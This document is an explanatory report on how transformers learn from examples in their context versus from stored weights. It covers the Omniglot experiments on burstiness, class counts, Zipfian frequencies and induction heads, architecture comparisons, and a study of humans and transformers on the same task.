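# In-context learning versus in-weights learning in transformers

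## Two ways to answer the same question, and how to tell them apart

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, can answer a question through in-context learning or in-weights learning. In-context learning (ICL) is answering from examples in the current input, with no change to the network's weights. In-weights learning (IWL) is answering from item-label pairs that training has stored in those weights. If a user gives a model the English translation of an invented word and then asks for that translation, the model can get it right only from the context. If the user asks for the capital of France and the prompt contains nothing else, the model must rely on its weights.

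For many questions, both the prompt and the weights contain the answer, so the reply is the same whichever source supplied it. To separate the two, researchers build small artificial tasks in which they control what the context offers and what the weights could have stored. Their interest is partly practical. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long input.

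### The network and its training

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one in a language model, and an image or a label in most of the experiments below. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then processes these vectors. In the standard design, each layer has several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

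Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. For every position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, and the weights sum to one. To "attend" to a token is to give its position a large weight. In the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the head's output at position i is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

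where x_j is the vector at position j, A_ij is the attention weight, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information moves. Where a head takes information from is thus separate from what it takes. An MLP block, by contrast, works on each position by itself.

Heads and MLP blocks add their results to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because a later layer can use whatever an earlier layer has added. At the end, the network converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each possible output, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

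The weights start random. At each training step, the network makes predictions for a batch of sequences, a loss function measures how little probability the network gave the correct answers, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. IWL results from many such steps. ICL happens after training, within a single pass through the network, with its weights fixed.

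### Fixed labels and reshuffled labels

Neural networks could learn from a few examples in their input before large language models existed, but only because researchers trained them specifically to do so. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that takes a small set of labelled examples and an unlabelled item and outputs the item's label, with no further training for new classes. This kind of training, called few-shot meta-training, is divided into episodes, each a separate small classification problem. The labels usually change between episodes, so a character labelled 3 in one may be labelled 1 in the next. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) explains that this is done to stop the model from slowly storing the pairings in its weights. Because memorizing the pairings doesn't help when they change, the model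 has to use the context.

In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, each item keeps the same label throughout and appears without worked examples, so the model can get the answer only from its weights.

Language partly resembles both cases. Words recur and mostly keep their meanings, as in supervised training, but a rare word tends to appear several times in one passage and then not again for a long while. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from examples in its prompt even though nobody had reshuffled labels during its training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of the training data that could produce this result, so they needed a task intermediate between the two kinds of training.

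The term "in-context learning" also has a broader meaning. Olsson and colleagues mostly use it to mean that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones, which they measure as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The Omniglot experiments test the narrower sense, learning a specific task from examples. The two tend to occur together, but a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

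### The Omniglot task

Omniglot is a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. It has 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. A character is a class, and one drawing of it is an exemplar.

Each of Chan and colleagues' training sequences has 17 elements: eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query. The eight pairs are the context. The network must output the query's label, and only this prediction enters the loss. Labels are integers, and every class keeps the same integer throughout training. The network is tiny compared with language models, with 12 layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers per position and about 830,000 weights. A small image network, trained along with the rest, turns the drawings into vectors.

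In a bursty sequence, the context contains the query's class, often several times. In this task, three of the eight context pairs come from the query's class. Another three come from a second class, so that a network can't reliably answer correctly by repeating the most frequent label, and the remaining two come from other classes. For non-bursty sequences, Chan and colleagues drew the pairs at random from the whole set. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context of only about one in 200 of these sequences. The share of bursty sequences, written P(bursty), strongly affects which solution a network learns.

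In a non-bursty sequence, the model nearly always has to recall the label from its weights. In a bursty sequence, it can either do that, since the character has had the same label throughout training, or copy the label from the context, where it appears next to other drawings of the same character.

### One character, four sequences

Suppose that throughout training character A has label 24, B has 25, C has 7 and D has 311. A bursty training sequence might run:

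A 24, B 25, C 7, A 24, B 25, A 24, D 311, B 25, A ?

An in-context solution matches the query to the earlier drawings of A and copies their label, 24, while an in-weights solution maps the query directly to 24. Both give the same loss, so the training loss doesn't show which solution the network has found.

The in-context test pulls them apart by changing the labels. It shows two classes, four exemplars of each, and assigns them 0 and 1 at random in every new sequence:

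A 0, B 1, B 1, A 0, A 0, B 1, A 0, B 1, A ?

The in-context solution gives 0, which counts as correct, while the in-weights solution still gives 24. Scoring compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so a network that ignores the pairings is right half the time, as is one that copies a label from the context at random. Chan and colleagues normally ran this test on characters held out of training, for which the weights contain no label. Scores on trained characters were similar but slightly higher.

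For the in-weights test the labels stay as they were in training, but the query's class is missing from the context:

C 7, D 311, B 25, and five more classes, then A ?

Copying a label from the context cannot help here, since every label there belongs to a character other than the one being queried. The model can get 24 only from the pairing stored in its weights. Any training label could be the answer, so chance accuracy is about 1/1,600.

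Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, added a stricter variant called the flip test, which swaps the training labels of two classes in the context. The context now pairs A with 25 and B with 24. Both labels appear in the context, but if the query is A, in-context learning gives 25 and in-weights learning gives 24.

| Sequence (query: A) | Labels in the context | In-context solution | In-weights solution | Chance |
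|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence | A 24, B 25, two other pairs | 24, correct | 24, correct | – |
| In-context test | A 0, B 1 | 0, correct | 24, outside the scoring | 1/2 |
| In-weights test | eight other classes, training labels | no match, wrong | 24, correct | about 1/1,600 |
| Flip test | A 25, B 24 | 25, scored as correct | 24, scored as wrong | 1/2 |

This logic does not depend on images. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies it to pairs of symbols, with 16 common symbols and 64 rare ones. Its in-context test uses only rare symbols, so the network has to find the pair in its context. Its in-weights test uses only common symbols and leaves the relevant pair out of the context.

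### Matching and copying inside the network

The best-understood mechanism for the in-context solution is the induction head. Given a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], this attention head finds the earlier [A] and raises the probability of [B]. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two properties, which they check on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

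An induction head usually relies on another head in an earlier layer, and the example above shows why. At the query, the network has to output the label 24. It can't get the label by attending to an earlier drawing of A, because the label comes after the drawing and information in these networks flows only forwards. It could get the label by attending to it directly, but the vector there at first represents only "24" and its position in the sequence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the label and the query therefore initially have no information in common, so the induction head can't match them.

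A head in the first layer solves this problem by attending from each token to the previous one and copying information from it. The label's position then contains something like "24, preceded by A". In the second layer, the induction head compares the query with this copied information, attends to the matching position, and copies "24" to the query's position, where it raises the score of that output. Two attention layers with one head each are enough for a task of item-label pairs. The same work removed the MLP blocks because they were neither necessary nor useful for this task.

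This procedure does not depend on what A and 24 are, so it works on characters that never appeared in training and on labels that have just changed. An in-weights solution cannot do this because it has to store a separate pairing for every class. The match has to be approximate, since no two people draw a character identically. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such approximate matching also accounts for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was causal in small attention-only networks but mainly correlational in large models, so the proposal was still a hypothesis for language models in 2022.

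### Preference and ability

Chan and colleagues call a network's tendency towards one solution a "bias" because neither solution is wrong. If every training sequence has paired A with 24 and the current context pairs it with 0, nothing in the network's training determines which pairing to follow. The in-context test therefore measures preference, meaning which source of information governs the output. Ability, by contrast, is whether the network has a working mechanism for reading the answer from the context. A score well above chance is evidence of both this ability and a preference for the context. A low score could mean that the mechanism never formed, or that it exists but a stored label outweighs it.

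An appendix to the same work contains a clear case of the second kind. Chan and colleagues rescored the in-context test, allowing every training label as an answer instead of only the two in the context. Networks trained on data in which a few classes are very common did noticeably worse under this scoring, though still above chance, because they output either of the context labels less often. The same networks did very well when only those two labels counted, so they could match the query to the right examples even though their output often did not reflect it.

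The usual scoring thus mostly measures ability, since it excludes the stored label from the possible answers, whereas the flip test includes it. In a version of the task with ready-made image vectors, Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,600 classes never reached 0.5 on the flip test, meaning they chose the stored label more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 classes exceeded 0.5 for part of training.

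Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used the flip test to track the balance between the two ways of answering during training. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, their network could answer either from the pairings in the context or by a hybrid method that combines pairings stored in its weights with the labels in the context. The flip score fell during this period, so the balance was shifting while the network could still use both methods.

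*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) turns the same idea into a single number. It gives the network a prompt whose examples conflict with the current training task and measures the error of the prediction against each of the two possible answers:

$$S_{\mathrm{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\mathrm{IWL}}}{E_{\mathrm{ICL}} + E_{\mathrm{IWL}}}$$

Here E_ICL is the error relative to the answer that the context implies, and E_IWL is the error relative to the answer from training. A score near 1 indicates reliance on the context, and a score near 0 indicates reliance on the weights. For example, if E_ICL is 0.1 and E_IWL is 0.9, the score is 0.9. Because the score is a ratio, it measures only relative preference, so a network that is badly wrong by both standards can still score 0.5.

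Another approach is to remove the in-weights solution during training. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained four network designs, some of which reuse layers, on the Omniglot task. The designs differed in how much in-context accuracy they retained when labels were fixed, but all four came close to 100% within a million steps when labels were reassigned in every sequence. The gap under fixed labels therefore cannot be because some designs are unable to learn the in-context solution, although this does not establish what each network trained on fixed labels still contained.

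The in-weights test also has a weakness. When every training sequence is bursty, the network always sees the correct label somewhere in the context during training, but the test context doesn't contain it. Singh and colleagues found that the in-weights score rose very slowly even though accuracy on training sequences was 100%. They then replaced one label in the test context with the correct one, next to the wrong character. Scores improved, even though this pairing gives no information about which label belongs to the query, so the weights held more than the standard test had revealed. When some training sequences are non-bursty, the in-weights test resembles those sequences and scores are far higher. It is therefore risky to compare in-weights scores between experiments that differ in P(bursty).

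## Experiments on burstiness, rare classes and changing labels

In their 2022 experiments, Chan and colleagues changed one property of the Omniglot training data at a time and kept the network the same. With all classes equally common, they varied the share of bursty sequences, the number of classes, the number of labels per class and the variation among a class's drawings. They trained each network for 500,000 steps. They ran each condition three times in the experiment on variation among drawings and five times in the others.

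The two test scores generally moved in opposite directions, and none of these networks kept both high. Unequal class frequencies made it possible to keep both high, as the next section describes.

### The share of bursty sequences

Raising P(bursty) raised accuracy on the in-context test and lowered it on the in-weights test. A rough calculation shows why. Take a network that copies perfectly from the context but has stored no pairings at all. On a bursty sequence its loss is close to zero. On a non-bursty one it can only guess among 1,600 equally common labels, which costs ln 1,600, or about 7.4. Its average loss is therefore roughly

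$$L_{\text{copy}} \approx (1 - P(\text{bursty})) \times \ln 1600$$

This loss is 7.4 when no sequence is bursty, 3.7 when half are, 0.74 when 90% are, and zero when all are. A network that has memorized every pairing has a loss near zero in all four cases. Burstiness therefore makes copying nearly as effective as memorizing without making memorizing less effective, so a network that has learned to copy has little left to gain from storing labels.

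Part of the fall in in-weights accuracy may reflect the weakness of the in-weights test described earlier rather than missing pairings.

In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) varied burstiness in another way, on a network of the same depth and width. They kept 90% of sequences bursty and changed how many of the eight context drawings came from the query's class. Three such drawings produced better in-context learning than one. More repetition also slowed in-weights learning early in training, but all the networks ended at the same in-weights accuracy.

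### The number of classes

When Chan and colleagues raised the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600, with P(bursty) fixed at 0.9, in-context accuracy rose and in-weights accuracy fell. Omniglot has only 1,623 characters, so they created more classes by rotating each training character in 90-degree steps and mirroring the results. This gave eight classes per character, or 12,800 in total, and in-context accuracy rose again. Late in training, between 400,000 and 500,000 steps, the networks trained on 12,800 classes showed strong in-context learning and no in-weights learning, even though one training sequence in ten was non-bursty and almost always required a stored label.

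When classes are equally common, adding more of them makes each one rarer. A network trained on 1,600 classes sees any given character a sixteenth as often as one trained on 100. This slows memorization, because the network mainly improves its stored label for a character when that character appears. Matching and copying work the same way for every character, so every bursty sequence trains them.

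Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. Even when Chan and colleagues compared networks by how often they had seen each character, the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to reach a similar in-weights accuracy than a network with fewer classes. They did not isolate the remaining cause. One possible cause is that a small network has more pairings to keep apart. Another is that, by the time the network has seen each of 1,600 characters as often, it has had far more practice at copying and so makes fewer errors that memorizing would correct.

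Chan and colleagues point out that some characters look the same after the rotations and reflections used to reach 12,800 classes. A plain circle, for example, would become eight classes with identical pictures but different labels, so its label would no longer be predictable from its appearance. Some of the gain at 12,800 classes may come from this ambiguity rather than from the number of classes.

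Later runs by Bratulić and colleagues confirm the main effect and give a better idea of how many classes it requires. In-context learning was poor and unstable with 200 to 600 classes, much better with 1,000, although some runs still failed, and strong and stable at the highest numbers. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough alone. A later section on the theory of learning speeds discusses why there is a threshold.

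### Several labels for one class

Words often have more than one meaning, but a word tends to keep the same meaning throughout a passage. To imitate this, Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of these at random and used it every time the character appeared. Character A might have label 24 in one sequence and 610 in the next. In-context accuracy increased with the number of labels per character, with P(bursty) again set to 0.9.

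Giving each class several labels works differently from the previous two changes, because it limits how well a network can do from its weights alone. With one label per class, a network can answer a bursty sequence perfectly either by recalling the label from its weights or by copying it from the context. If a class has m equally likely labels, a network using only its weights can at best narrow the answer down to those m, so its loss cannot fall below ln m, which is about 0.69 with two labels and 2.1 with eight. It can get below that only by using the context, which still gives the exact answer. In the extreme case, where labels are reassigned in every sequence, the task becomes the few-shot meta-training described earlier.

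### Variation among drawings of one class

Chan and colleagues also varied how much the members of a class differ. In the simplest condition, each class consisted of a single image. In intermediate conditions, they added new random noise to the image's pixels each time they showed it. The hardest condition used the full Omniglot classes, which contain different drawings of the same character.

In-context accuracy tended to rise with variation, even though the network had to recognize that two different drawings show the same character. In-weights accuracy fell. Variation made both solutions harder but did more damage to memorization. This is probably because the network must tell the query apart from 1,599 other characters to recall a label, but only has to find the best match among eight drawings to copy one. The benefit was limited because full Omniglot is a harder recognition problem for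 either solution, which capped both scores.

### Rarity or difficulty?

Bratulić and colleagues argue that many classes, rare classes and noisy labels all promote in-context learning for the same reason, which is that they make the answers hard to store in the weights. To test this without changing the number of classes, they replaced the label of the query's class with another class's label in a fifth of the training sequences. In bursty sequences, they made the same replacement in the context. Networks trained on 200, 400 or 600 classes learned in context only when the labels were swapped this way.

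This shows that in-context learning doesn't require a very large number of classes, but it doesn't cleanly test the effect of difficulty. Swapping labels makes memorizing harder, but it also makes the context the only place to find the correct answer, so it directly rewards copying, as multiple labels per class do. A more telling result from the same work is that when the network that processes the images had already been trained, in-weights learning became fast and in-context learning did not emerge, even though good image vectors should also make it easier to match one drawing to another.

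In-context learning also depends on how hard it is to match the query to an example in the context. Bratulić and colleagues replaced the query class's drawings in the context with exact copies of the query image. In-context accuracy was higher and held up better during training, and a single copy was enough to produce this effect. They conclude that burstiness is not essential, but a context with one copy of the query is still bursty as this report uses the term. Their result rules out the need for several repetitions, but the answer may still need to be in the context.

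This result can be reconciled with the 2022 result, in which identical images were the worst condition for in-context learning, if both depend on how hard matching is relative to memorizing. When a class consists of a single image, the network can match it and memorize it equally easily. If the context repeats the query exactly but the class still has many drawings, matching within a sequence is trivial, while memorizing still requires the network to generalize across drawings.

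Bratulić and colleagues explain the benefit of copies by how an induction head forms. One head must attach each item to its label, and a later head must match the query to earlier items. Neither step lowers the loss much without the other. Exact copies make the matching almost trivial, so the network can first learn to attach items to labels. In a smaller network with three layers and one head per layer, each label attended to the preceding image, as expected, only when training included exact copies.

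Burstiness alone also failed on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD, three collections of photographs and textures. Exact copies produced strong in-context learning on all three. Bratulić and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the images, which makes matching harder. But these collections supplied only 80, 91 and 37 training classes, far fewer than are needed on Omniglot, so the small number of classes could also explain the failure.

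The gains were smaller for electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG). The test had three possible answers, so chance was 33%. Networks trained with burstiness alone scored between 33% and 34% on three new datasets. Those trained with label swapping as well scored 35% to 39%, and those trained with burstiness, label swapping and exact copies scored 38% to 48%.

### Is attention necessary?

In-context learning in language models attracted attention just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so the architecture might have been the deciding factor. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size state. Without attention, it can't look back at an earlier drawing once the query arrives, so the state must already contain whatever information it needs.

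Chan and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, a variant with gates that control what the state keeps, on 1,600 classes at P(bursty) = 0.9. They tried versions with 2 and 12 layers and ran each version 15 times with different learning rates and warm-up periods. None rose above chance on the in-context test, while transformers did. The models were only roughly matched in size, since the 12-layer LSTM had about three-quarters as many weights as the transformer. The recurrent networks' in-weights accuracy was similar to the transformers' or slightly lower, so a stronger preference for memorizing does not explain their failure on the in-context test.

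A wider search contradicted the claim that recurrent networks cannot learn in context on such data. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures on the same Omniglot task. Besides transformers and recurrent networks, they tested convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions through a sliding window. They also tested several newer designs related to state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state, as recurrent networks do, but are easier to train in parallel.

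No architecture learned in context when P(bursty) was 0. At 0.5, a Llama 2-style transformer and the newer design Hyena strongly favored the context, but a GPT-2-style transformer did not. At 0.9, the GPT-2-style transformer did too, as did the attention-free designs Mamba, H3 and RWKV. Even at P(bursty) = 1, the recurrent and convolutional networks mostly memorized, as did the newer designs S4 and RetNet. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs.

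These are averages over many training settings. In the best runs, every architecture except one of the convolutional networks learned in context. All three recurrent types did so at P(bursty) = 0.9, where the 2022 experiments had found no in-context learning in recurrent networks. Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent successes to a lucky choice of settings.

The gap between best and average is just as clear in a simpler task, where a model is given 31 symbol pairs and must complete another. The pairings change in every prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help. In some prompts the queried symbol isn't in any of the 31 pairs, so even a perfect model would have an accuracy below 1. The table gives accuracies for the hardest version.

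| Architecture | Best run | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| GRU (another gated recurrent network) | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Mamba (state-space design) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-style transformer | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-style transformer | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A gated recurrent network can thus come close to a transformer, but it does so in few training settings. Mamba, which has no attention, reliably matches the transformers.

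Even networks without recurrence or attention can learn in context. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that plain MLPs did so on synthetic tasks with compute comparable to that of transformers, and sometimes less. They did better than transformers on tasks that required reasoning about relations between items, where researchers had generally expected MLPs to be weak. The 2022 comparison still shows that, on data that also allow memorizing, transformers learn in context under a much wider range of training settings than older recurrent networks do.

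### Transformers that reuse their layers

Architecture also matters among transformers. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary transformers of 4 and 12 layers with two designs that reuse layers. Their looped network ran the same four layers three times in each pass, giving it a depth of 12. Their grown network started with four layers and expanded to eight at step 50,000 and to 12 at step 100,000, each time by duplicating its middle four layers. The copies then trained independently.

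Every training sequence was bursty and labels were fixed. Over 40 million training steps and four runs per design, the grown and looped networks kept higher in-context accuracy than the ordinary 12-layer network but had lower in-weights accuracy. The grown and looped networks had similar in-context accuracy, but the looped network's in-weights accuracy was significantly lower. In all these runs, in-context accuracy rose early and then gradually declined, which a later section examines.

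Kapl and colleagues suggest that copying or repeating early computations makes a context-based solution harder to displace. For the grown network, starting shallow may matter more than the duplication itself, because an ordinary four-layer transformer had similar scores on both tests. The looped network has a third as many distinct layers, which could by itself leave less room for storing pairings.

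When labels changed in every sequence, making memorization useless, the four-layer, grown and looped networks all learned to use the context earlier than the 12-layer one. Their advantage in in-context learning therefore does not come only from memorizing less well.

### From characters to text

The experimenters chose the data and kept the network the same, so the 2022 results are evidence that burstiness and a large number of classes cause in-context learning within this task. The negative results are less conclusive because each holds only for a certain amount of training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* accordingly summarizes the earlier findings as showing that, without such properties, in-context learning takes significantly more training or does not appear.

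The same properties may not explain in-context learning in language models, because the Omniglot task differs from training on text in ways that could change the result. The Omniglot network learns to predict only the query's label, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Text also contains many exact repetitions, and Bratulić and colleagues found repeated word sequences up to 20 tokens long within windows of 2,048 tokens in samples from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and C4. Their experiments with copied images suggest that such repetition could matter a great deal, but counting repetitions doesn't show what a language model would learn without them.

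Burstiness is harder to define in text. In a bursty Omniglot sequence, a character has the same label every time it appears, so an earlier example always predicts the label correctly. In text, a repeated word may be followed by a different word each time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore treats the share of sequences containing a repetition as too coarse a measure for language modelling, and uses the frequency and the reliability of repeated word pairs as separate measures. P(bursty) combines the two, so the Omniglot results cannot show how much each contributes.

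## Experiments on Zipfian class frequencies

No network in the 2022 experiments kept high scores on both the in-context and in-weights tests when all classes were equally common. But language models learn in both ways, and some words are much more common than others. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the Omniglot experiment with a few very common characters and a long tail of rare ones.

### Zipf's law in numbers

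If the words of a large text are ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law, and *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes it as holding approximately in almost all natural languages. An exponent α turns it into a family of distributions. With N classes, the class of rank x has probability

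$$p(x) = \frac{1/x^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1/k^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 all classes are equally common, and larger exponents concentrate the data on the top ranks.

Chan and colleagues used 12,800 classes. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the most common class makes up about 10% of the data. The ten most common classes make up 29%, ranks 11 to 100 make up 23%, ranks 101 to 1,000 make up 23%, and the remaining 11,800 classes make up 25%. The rarest class makes up about 0.0008%. With an exponent of 3, the top three classes make up 97%.

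What matters for memorization is how often a class appears as the query, since only the query's label enters the loss. A run of 500,000 steps contains 16 million queries if each step uses 32 sequences, the batch size that Singh and colleagues later used for the same network. The expected numbers are then:

| | Exponent 0 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest class | 0.008% | 10% | 61% | 83% |
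| Share of the ten commonest | 0.08% | 29% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Queries from the commonest class | 1,250 | 1.6 million | 9.7 million | 13.3 million |
| Queries from the tenth class | 1,250 | 159,000 | 97,000 | 13,300 |
| Queries from the rarest class | 1,250 | 125 | 0.06 | 0.000006 |

With a Zipf exponent of 1, about 1,275 of the 12,800 classes are more common than they would be under equal frequencies, and the other 11,500 or so are rarer. With an exponent of 3, only about 240 classes supply one or more queries on average over the whole run.

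### The 2022 results by exponent

Chan and colleagues kept P(bursty) at 0.9, trained three networks per condition and averaged accuracy between steps 400,000 and 500,000. They measured ICL on unseen characters, as before, but tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common classes and on the rest.

With equal frequencies, the networks showed strong ICL and no IWL. As the exponent rose, ICL fell and IWL of the common classes increased. Both were high at exponent 1. At exponent 3, ICL had disappeared and IWL of the ten most common classes had also declined. Chan and colleagues attribute this decline to the extreme concentration on three of those classes. The tenth most common class would account for about 13,000 queries at exponent 3, compared with 159,000 at exponent 1. IWL of the remaining classes stayed at chance for every exponent.

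That last result doesn't show at which rank the network stopped memorizing labels. At exponent 1, the eleventh class supplies about 145,000 queries, nearly as many as the tenth, so the network is unlikely to have learned one and not the other. But if the test drew evenly from the 12,790 remaining classes, as the ordinary in-weights test does, a network that had memorized every label from rank 11 to rank 100 would still score only 0.7%, which looks like zero on a bar chart.

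The in-context test uses the labels 0 and 1, which in the skewed runs also belonged to the two most common classes. Chan and colleagues note that this makes the test harder, because the network has to overcome associations it has already learned. At exponent 3, label 0 is correct for 83% of training queries and label 1 for 10%. A network biased strongly enough to always answer 0 would score 50% on the test, even if it could match the drawings. This bias could therefore explain some of the loss of ICL at high exponents.

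### Why exponent 1 allowed both

Chan and colleagues propose that common classes recur often enough for the network to store their labels, while the long tail of rare classes induces ICL. They present the tail's role as a presumption, but the arithmetic supports it. The network needs stored labels mainly for non-bursty sequences, which make up a tenth of the data. At exponent 1, the most common class supplies about 160,000 non-bursty queries and the rarest about 12, compared with 125 for every class under equal frequencies. The network is therefore trained much more on recalling a few labels than it would be with equal frequencies.

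At a Zipf exponent of 1, the query comes from a class ranked below 1,000 in a quarter of the training sequences. These classes are slow to memorize, but most of the sequences are bursty, so the network can lower its loss by copying the label from the context. At exponent 3, classes ranked below 1,000 make up less than 0.0001% of the data. The query in nearly every bursty sequence is then one of three characters, and once the network has memorized their labels, copying can hardly lower the loss further.

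The best exponent therefore can't be a constant. Whether a class counts as rare depends on how often the network has seen it, which depends on the length of training as well as the number of classes. If the exponent-1 run were a hundred times longer, even the rarest class would appear as the query about 12,500 times, ten times as often as each class did in the equal-frequency run that showed no IWL. Chan and colleagues warn that the exponent that allows both abilities may differ between training regimes.

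### What longer training changed

Singh and colleagues trained networks for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer than in the 2022 experiments, with every sequence bursty. Compared with equal frequencies, exponent 1 greatly delayed the peak of ICL, which then declined gradually. IWL was also higher, so a network stopped at the right time had both abilities. They found no other effective way to obtain both in one network. The 2022 result at exponent 1 was therefore measured during training and doesn't establish a stable end state.

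The class frequencies may explain why the slow decline resembled the one with 12,800 equally common classes. If the skewed runs used 1,600 classes, the paper's usual number, the rarest class at exponent 1 would have a frequency of about 1 in 12,700. For the rarest characters, the skew would then have nearly the same effect as an eightfold increase in the number of classes.

At exponent 2, ICL never emerged. This is more surprising than its absence at exponent 3 in 2022, because every training sequence now contained the answer, so copying alone could have solved the task. The skew apparently made memorizing so quick that copying could add little. IWL accuracy was high, but the test queries had the same skew as the training data, so a network that had learned only the most common class would have scored about 61%.

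### Having both abilities and dividing the work

The claim that a single network can both recall labels and learn from context is easy to confuse with the claim that it recalls the labels of common items and looks up those of rare ones in the context. Singh and colleagues describe the 2022 result in the second way. Theory gives some reason to expect this division. In the model presented in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each input goes to whichever predictor is expected to be more accurate on it.

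The 2022 tests support only the claim about abilities. On each test, only the context or only the weights could supply the right answer, so the scores don't show which one the network uses when both are available. Running the flip test separately on common and rare training classes would test this directly. If the network relies on its weights for common classes and on context for rare ones, it should give the stored label for common characters and the context's label for rare ones.

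There is also some evidence against a clean division. As mentioned earlier, when any label counted as an answer, networks trained at exponent 1 often gave one from outside the context, although they were still the only networks to score significantly above chance on both tests. They did this on unseen characters, for which the weights hold no answer, so they did not reliably use the context for unfamiliar items. Chan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network can process a sequence in both ways but is uncertain which result to output.

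### People and transformers on the same task

Averages over several networks can also mislead. If half the networks learn only from context and the other half only memorize, average scores for both abilities can look fairly good even though no network has both. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, examined learners individually and found this kind of split at a Zipf exponent of 1.

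The task was simple enough for people to do online. Seven pictures and seven digits appeared in a ring, with a query picture in the middle. A copy of the query was always in the ring during training, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Participants were not told this rule. On each of 150 trials, they pressed a digit and saw whether it was right. They could succeed by memorizing the digit for each picture or by discovering the rule, which also works for new pictures.

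Four groups of about 30 people saw query pictures sampled from a Zipfian distribution, with an exponent of 0, 1, 2 or 4 depending on the group. In 150 trials, the most common picture appeared once at exponent 0, 25 times at exponent 1, 92 times at exponent 2 and 139 times at exponent 4. The transformers had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Thirty networks were trained on each distribution for 5,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. Chance accuracy was 10% in both the in-context test, which used new pictures, and the in-weights test, which left the query picture out of the ring.

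| Training distribution | People, in-context | People, in-weights | Transformers, in-context | Transformers, in-weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% | near 100% | chance |
| Exponent 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% | near chance | near 100% |

People did about equally well during training whatever the distribution, averaging 85.6% accuracy by the final block, so the skew changed how they solved the task but not whether they could solve it. When a familiar picture appeared with a new digit in the ring, people and transformers trained on equal frequencies gave the new digit, while those trained on strongly skewed data gave the memorized one. A preregistered replication with 30 new people per group confirmed the main effects. However, the 97.4% is less impressive than it looks because the test used the training frequencies, so at exponent 4 most trials tested the digit for the same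 picture.

In both transformers and people, the changeover between learning from context and memorizing came at an exponent of about 1. Across all the distributions, 26.7% of the transformers learned only from context and 66.7% only memorized. The remaining 6.7%, all trained at exponent 1, scored above chance on both tests but had not learned the rule. They picked at random from the digits in the ring, which raises the chance of being right from one in ten to about one in seven. Five of the human participants (4%) did well on both tests.

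Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that exponent 1 only appears to allow both abilities, because averages mix networks of two kinds. This may not explain the 2022 result. If each of three networks had just one ability and their in-context accuracy averaged 83%, their in-weights accuracy could average at most 33%, but Chan and colleagues describe both scores as high. A difference in the training data could also matter. A tenth of the 2022 sequences were non-bursty, so even a network that copied well could still improve by storing labels, whereas in the ring task the answer was always in the context. Network size is a less likely explanation, since Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same split in networks of up to ten layers.

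Single networks acquired both abilities when trained on a mixed distribution that doesn't follow Zipf's law. Half the queries came from a uniform distribution and half from a Zipfian distribution with exponent 2. The most common picture then makes up about 30% of the data, compared with about 17% for people trained at exponent 1, while half of the data still consists of pictures that rarely recur. About 31 of 50 transformers did well on both tests, as did 17 of 50 people, who averaged 65.6% on the in-context test and 57.4% on the in-weights test.

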